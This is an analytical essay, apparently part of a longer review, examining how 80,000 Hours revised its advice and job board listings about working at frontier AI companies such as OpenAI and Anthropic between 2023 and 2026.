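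Unexpectedly fast AI progress explains the organisation's last two years well. Staff said in 2025 that AGI now seemed much closer than most of them would have guessed in 2020, and the pace of new models surprised the job board's manager again in 2026. These later changes can make the entry look like a correction that events overtook. But fast progress is a weaker explanation for the 2022 note, because staff wrote it four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most of the progress that changed their minds was still to come.

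A harsher reading is that the entry pushed 80,000 Hours in the wrong direction. Lempel predicted in 2019 that AI would take up less of its content, staff thought by 2022 that they were underemphasising it, and in 2024 it was the subject of fewer than a third of podcast episodes. A reader who believed in 2019 that 80,000 Hours wanted most of the community to work on AI was closer to its 2026 position than its staff were at the time. But the entry can't have caused much of this, since the main fixes were already in progress. There were other influences too. In the 2025 thread, zdgroff connected the renewed attention to factory farming and great-power war with a wider retreat from longtermism after the FTX era. The harsher reading also depends on the present focus being correct, which zdgroff and others dispute.

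The more likely mistake was the remedy staff chose. They tried to correct an impression about how much they valued AI by changing their mix of articles and episodes, which takes years to reverse. If they had put a figure in the entry, such as the 28% that Todd roughly endorsed a few months later, they could have revised it in an afternoon.

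## Jobs at AI companies: advice revised without an entry

The mistakes page has no entry about advising people to take jobs at frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours last added entries in early 2023, before publishing its main article on these jobs in June 2023 and substantially revising it in August 2024. So the missing entry doesn't mean that staff reviewed the old advice and found nothing wrong with it. Two older entries deal with similar reasoning.

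### Harmful jobs and risky research

One entry, from the review for June 2014 to April 2015, concerns replaceability. Some early content had suggested that people could take harmful jobs for indirect benefits, such as money to donate or skills to use later, because somebody else would do the same harm anyway. Staff regretted this and admitted they hadn't "vigorously" corrected the idea once it spread.

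80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) explained what was wrong with the replaceability argument, which holds that taking a harmful job does little harm if someone else would take it anyway. Replaceability shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If the true impact is half of what it seems, a very harmful job could still do a lot of harm. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, and the next-best candidate would probably be worse at the job. Staff also raised the moral objection that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it.

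Staff admitted more in this post than in the entry. They said they had used replaceability "as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs", and they apologised. But in both texts they worry only that readers may have turned down useful jobs, and don't ask whether anyone took a harmful one.

The other entry, about the adviser who was too relaxed about biology research, does describe someone who came to regret their work. The person published the research to advance their career, and later feared that it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. They had accepted some risk to the world in exchange for career capital, and a reader who joins an AI company's product team to learn about AI makes a similar trade. Staff don't make that connection or mention a fix. The entry concerns a single call about a different field, so it would be a stretch to say that they ignored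 a warning about AI.

### The advice in 2023

By May 2023, 80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. Eleven answered, and staff published the answers anonymously. Staff had picked people they knew disagreed on the question, so the answers are useful for the arguments they contain but not as a measure of expert opinion.

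One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The respondent reasoned that one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the field, but might learn enough to lead a new area of safety research. This assumes the newcomer contributes as much as an average conference author, but an engineer who helps build the largest models at a leading company probably speeds up AI development far more. The respondent also said the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as major labs and funders. 80,000 Hours is arguably another exception, since users clicked on vacancies on its job board about 960,000 times in 2024.

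Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, wrote the first version of the career review, published in June 2023. A copy of *Should you work at a leading AI company?* from 9 May 2024, before the main revision, gives the verdict as "it's complicated". Staff thought that broadly advancing capabilities was "probably harmful" because it leaves society less time to deal with the risks, but that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. The line between safety and capabilities research is blurry, and progress by careful companies might keep careless ones out of the field.

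They then guessed that it was right for 80,000 Hours to sometimes recommend jobs that "could harmfully advance AI capabilities", but warned that they could easily change their minds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", though staff weren't sure that any of them was balancing progress and caution well.

### What changed in August 2024

Staff decided in May 2024 to update the review because events of the past year had made them more concerned about working at these companies. The new version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), describes what happened at OpenAI.

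In autumn 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Altman regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. During the struggle he seemed willing to move the employees to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would no longer bind them. In spring 2024 several senior people left the "superalignment" safety team, reportedly in part because OpenAI had not given it the 20% of computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed.

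| | Copy from May 2024 | Revision of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "It's complicated" | "It's complicated" |
| Chance to reduce risk | "Many roles" | "Some roles" |
| Career capital | Among the best ways to gain it for AI | The same |
| Other advantage | Shaping the company's approach to safety | High pay and prestige |
| First drawback listed | Fierce competition for jobs | Contributing to AI that could cause extreme harm, or speeding it up |
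| Jobs to avoid | Some technical work, such as making the training of very large models more efficient; probably marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | The vast majority, including work on more powerful models, product, design, HR, sales and operations |
| Exception | Feeling "awesome" about the company as a force for good | Trusting its leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about it |

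The biggest change is that staff began treating safe jobs, rather than harmful ones, as the exceptions. They also stopped listing influence over the company as an advantage, and wrote that it probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. They removed the guess that 80,000 Hours should sometimes recommend harmful capabilities jobs. In July 2024 a forum commenter had asked staff to put the danger of building harmful AI at the top of the list of drawbacks, and in August it was there.

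### The current case for and against

The case for working at these companies rests mainly on jobs that directly address the risks. Staff recommend alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), some governance work, designing rules for releasing models safely, and security work to prevent model theft. They think people in such jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Insiders also have stronger models, more computing power and better information than outsiders. A responsible company could also set an example for others. Staff believe Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy" influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies.

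The case against taking these jobs is that the companies are trying to build powerful general AI, most of their jobs speed this up, and faster progress leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours staff find this argument "very powerful" but not always decisive. They point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. It made models easier to control but also more useful, so it arguably sped up the whole field. They guess that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but concede that people disagree strongly about which research does.

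They also consider whether slower progress could be dangerous. If computing power keeps accumulating while research on AI stalls, later progress might come too suddenly for society to adapt. OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend building and releasing AI quickly, but staff note that Altman's large ventures in computing power undermine it.

Much therefore depends on how responsible a given company is. 80,000 Hours staff warn that the company's employees are a biased source on this, and suggest looking for commitments that require the company to give something up, instead of statements. They also tell readers to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit, because colleagues and high pay can gradually change a person's views.

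Staff again reject the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, for much the same reasons as in 2015. They add that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so one more applicant means more work gets done.

In a footnote, however, 80,000 Hours doesn't fully reject the argument about the 6,000 authors. It worries that people could use the argument to justify unethical actions, and it advises looking for career capital elsewhere, but it thinks ruling out all harm in pursuit of a greater good is "too extreme and dogmatic". So 80,000 Hours has rejected replaceability as an excuse since 2015, but it still hasn't settled whether a harmful job can be acceptable for what a person learns there.

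Staff recommend an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risks. In another footnote, they disclose that he cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The copy from May 2024 mentions only the link to the funder. The new disclosure is an improvement, but it belongs nearer to the passage where staff compare the companies and cite a scorecard that ranks Anthropic first. The ties between the funder and Anthropic have continued to grow. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced leaving the same funder for a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Nothing here suggests that the funder influenced the advice.

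That comparison of companies is also old. A copy of the review saved on 2 September 2026 still describes the leading companies "as of summer 2024". Staff have since edited other parts, adding OpenAI's legal fight in 2024 and 2025 to end its nonprofit's direct control. Yet they tell readers to base their decision partly on how responsible each company is, and they warn that the review may go out of date quickly.

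### The job board

Critics objected more to the job board than to the review. A user could go straight from a listing to a company's application page without reading any of these arguments.

In May 2023 a forum user called Remmelt complained privately to 80,000 Hours staff about jobs listed under AI safety on their job board. The jobs included IT support at OpenAI and two roles at Anthropic, one for a product manager to prototype new services and one for a "prompt engineer and librarian" to document best practices for customers. Staff removed one engineering job at OpenAI. In February 2024 Remmelt found similar jobs still on the board and published the complaint.

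Hilton replied that working at an AI lab could be the best career step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was "the core reason" for listing such jobs. He also wrote that 80,000 Hours listed only jobs consistent with the review. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, took down the prompt engineer job because it fell below the board's standard. Staff had accidentally deleted links to the review from the company descriptions a few weeks earlier, and Barnes restored them.

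After the news about OpenAI that spring, Barnes limited the company's listings to security and direct safety work. In July 2024 another forum user, Raemon, called for 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the job board, citing its broken promise of computing power, its non-disparagement agreements and former employees' loss of confidence in it. Raemon thought some people might still do good there, but only those with unusual skill and a clear understanding of the company, and a public job board can't select for those qualities.

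Barnes had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety, but answered that the job board lists jobs in which people can help solve important problems or build career capital to do so, and is not an endorsement of the organisations. Barnes argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, its security staff would still do good, because the world would be better off if nobody stole its models. Raemon accepted this as a reasonable position on security jobs.

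They disagreed more about alignment jobs. Raemon worried about "safety-washing", in which a company labels ordinary product work as safety to improve its image, and thought there was a 60% chance that one listed alignment job was really capabilities work. Barnes judged such jobs largely by how OpenAI described its teams, and didn't expect those descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Barnes would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or whose stated goal became less focused on safety. These tests are useful, but a new employee could spend a year on the wrong work before a team failed one. Raemon had good reason to doubt the descriptions, since OpenAI had just broken a public promise to its best-known safety team.

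Other commenters doubted that disclaimers could stop a listing from looking like an endorsement. One suggested a separate section for organisations that 80,000 Hours endorsed. Another argued that anyone who learned about OpenAI's jobs only from the board was unlikely to contribute much to safety there. The board's slogan, which calls its jobs "handpicked" to help users tackle the world's most pressing problems, supports the critics. But nobody in the thread had evidence of what users believed. The commenter who suggested the separate section said a survey finding that fewer than 10% of users saw an endorsement would count in favour of the current approach. Barnes kept the jobs on the board and changed the wording of the disclaimers.

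In a later thread, a commenter accused 80,000 Hours of advertising capabilities and lobbying jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on its job board. Barnes replied that "our policy is to not post capabilities roles at the frontier companies", and asked which listings the commenter meant. 80,000 Hours also wouldn't post a harmful job in the hope that one of its readers would do less damage in it than someone else, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". This policy is stricter than the position Hilton took in February 2024, when he defended listing non-safety jobs, although non-safety jobs don't necessarily advance capabilities.

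In early 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. It doesn't mention that 80,000 Hours had tightened its own rules for OpenAI, which may explain part of the drop. It concedes that staff are "surely mistaken" in some of their judgements about which jobs to include.

The board is large enough for such judgements to matter. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found a position through it in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times higher. 80,000 Hours says a later survey of employers found about 181 more placements. These totals cover all kinds of employers and include fellowships and volunteer work, so jobs at AI companies are only part of them. The board narrowed its listings further towards AI in July 2026, so its rules for these companies have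 mattered more since then.

### Was the earlier advice a mistake?

The 2023 review was mostly reasonable given what staff could have known. They published it months before the OpenAI board crisis and hedged their trust in the companies. They also couldn't have known about the non-disparagement agreements, which kept former employees from telling outsiders what was wrong. But some warning signs were already public. Seven people had left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly over differences about safety, and Remmelt had complained about a race between companies a month before the review came out.

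Staff were slow to revise the review after OpenAI's board crisis. Six months later it still called OpenAI reasonably inclined towards safety, and the revision came three months after that. 80,000 Hours left this advice online after having reason to doubt it, as it had with its old article on career capital.

The job board is a clearer example of a mistake, because some listings fell short of standards staff had already set. In the 2023 review, staff guessed that commercialisation jobs were "somewhat likely to be harmful", but in early 2024 the board still included product engineering jobs at AI companies. Staff could have spotted this without any news from OpenAI. Remmelt had pointed out similar listings nine months earlier, and Barnes removed one soon after the complaint became public.

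80,000 Hours hasn't said that its 2023 advice was wrong. In the revised review, staff write that events at OpenAI suggest less investment in safety "than many had previously thought", but they don't say whether they were among the many. Barnes came closest to an admission in the July 2024 thread, where he conceded a smaller mistake. A commenter had complained that the board's description of OpenAI still mentioned only that the company was the subject of news stories about its safety work. Barnes explained that staff had written this while the news was breaking, called the failure to update it "my mistake", and promised to fix it within days.
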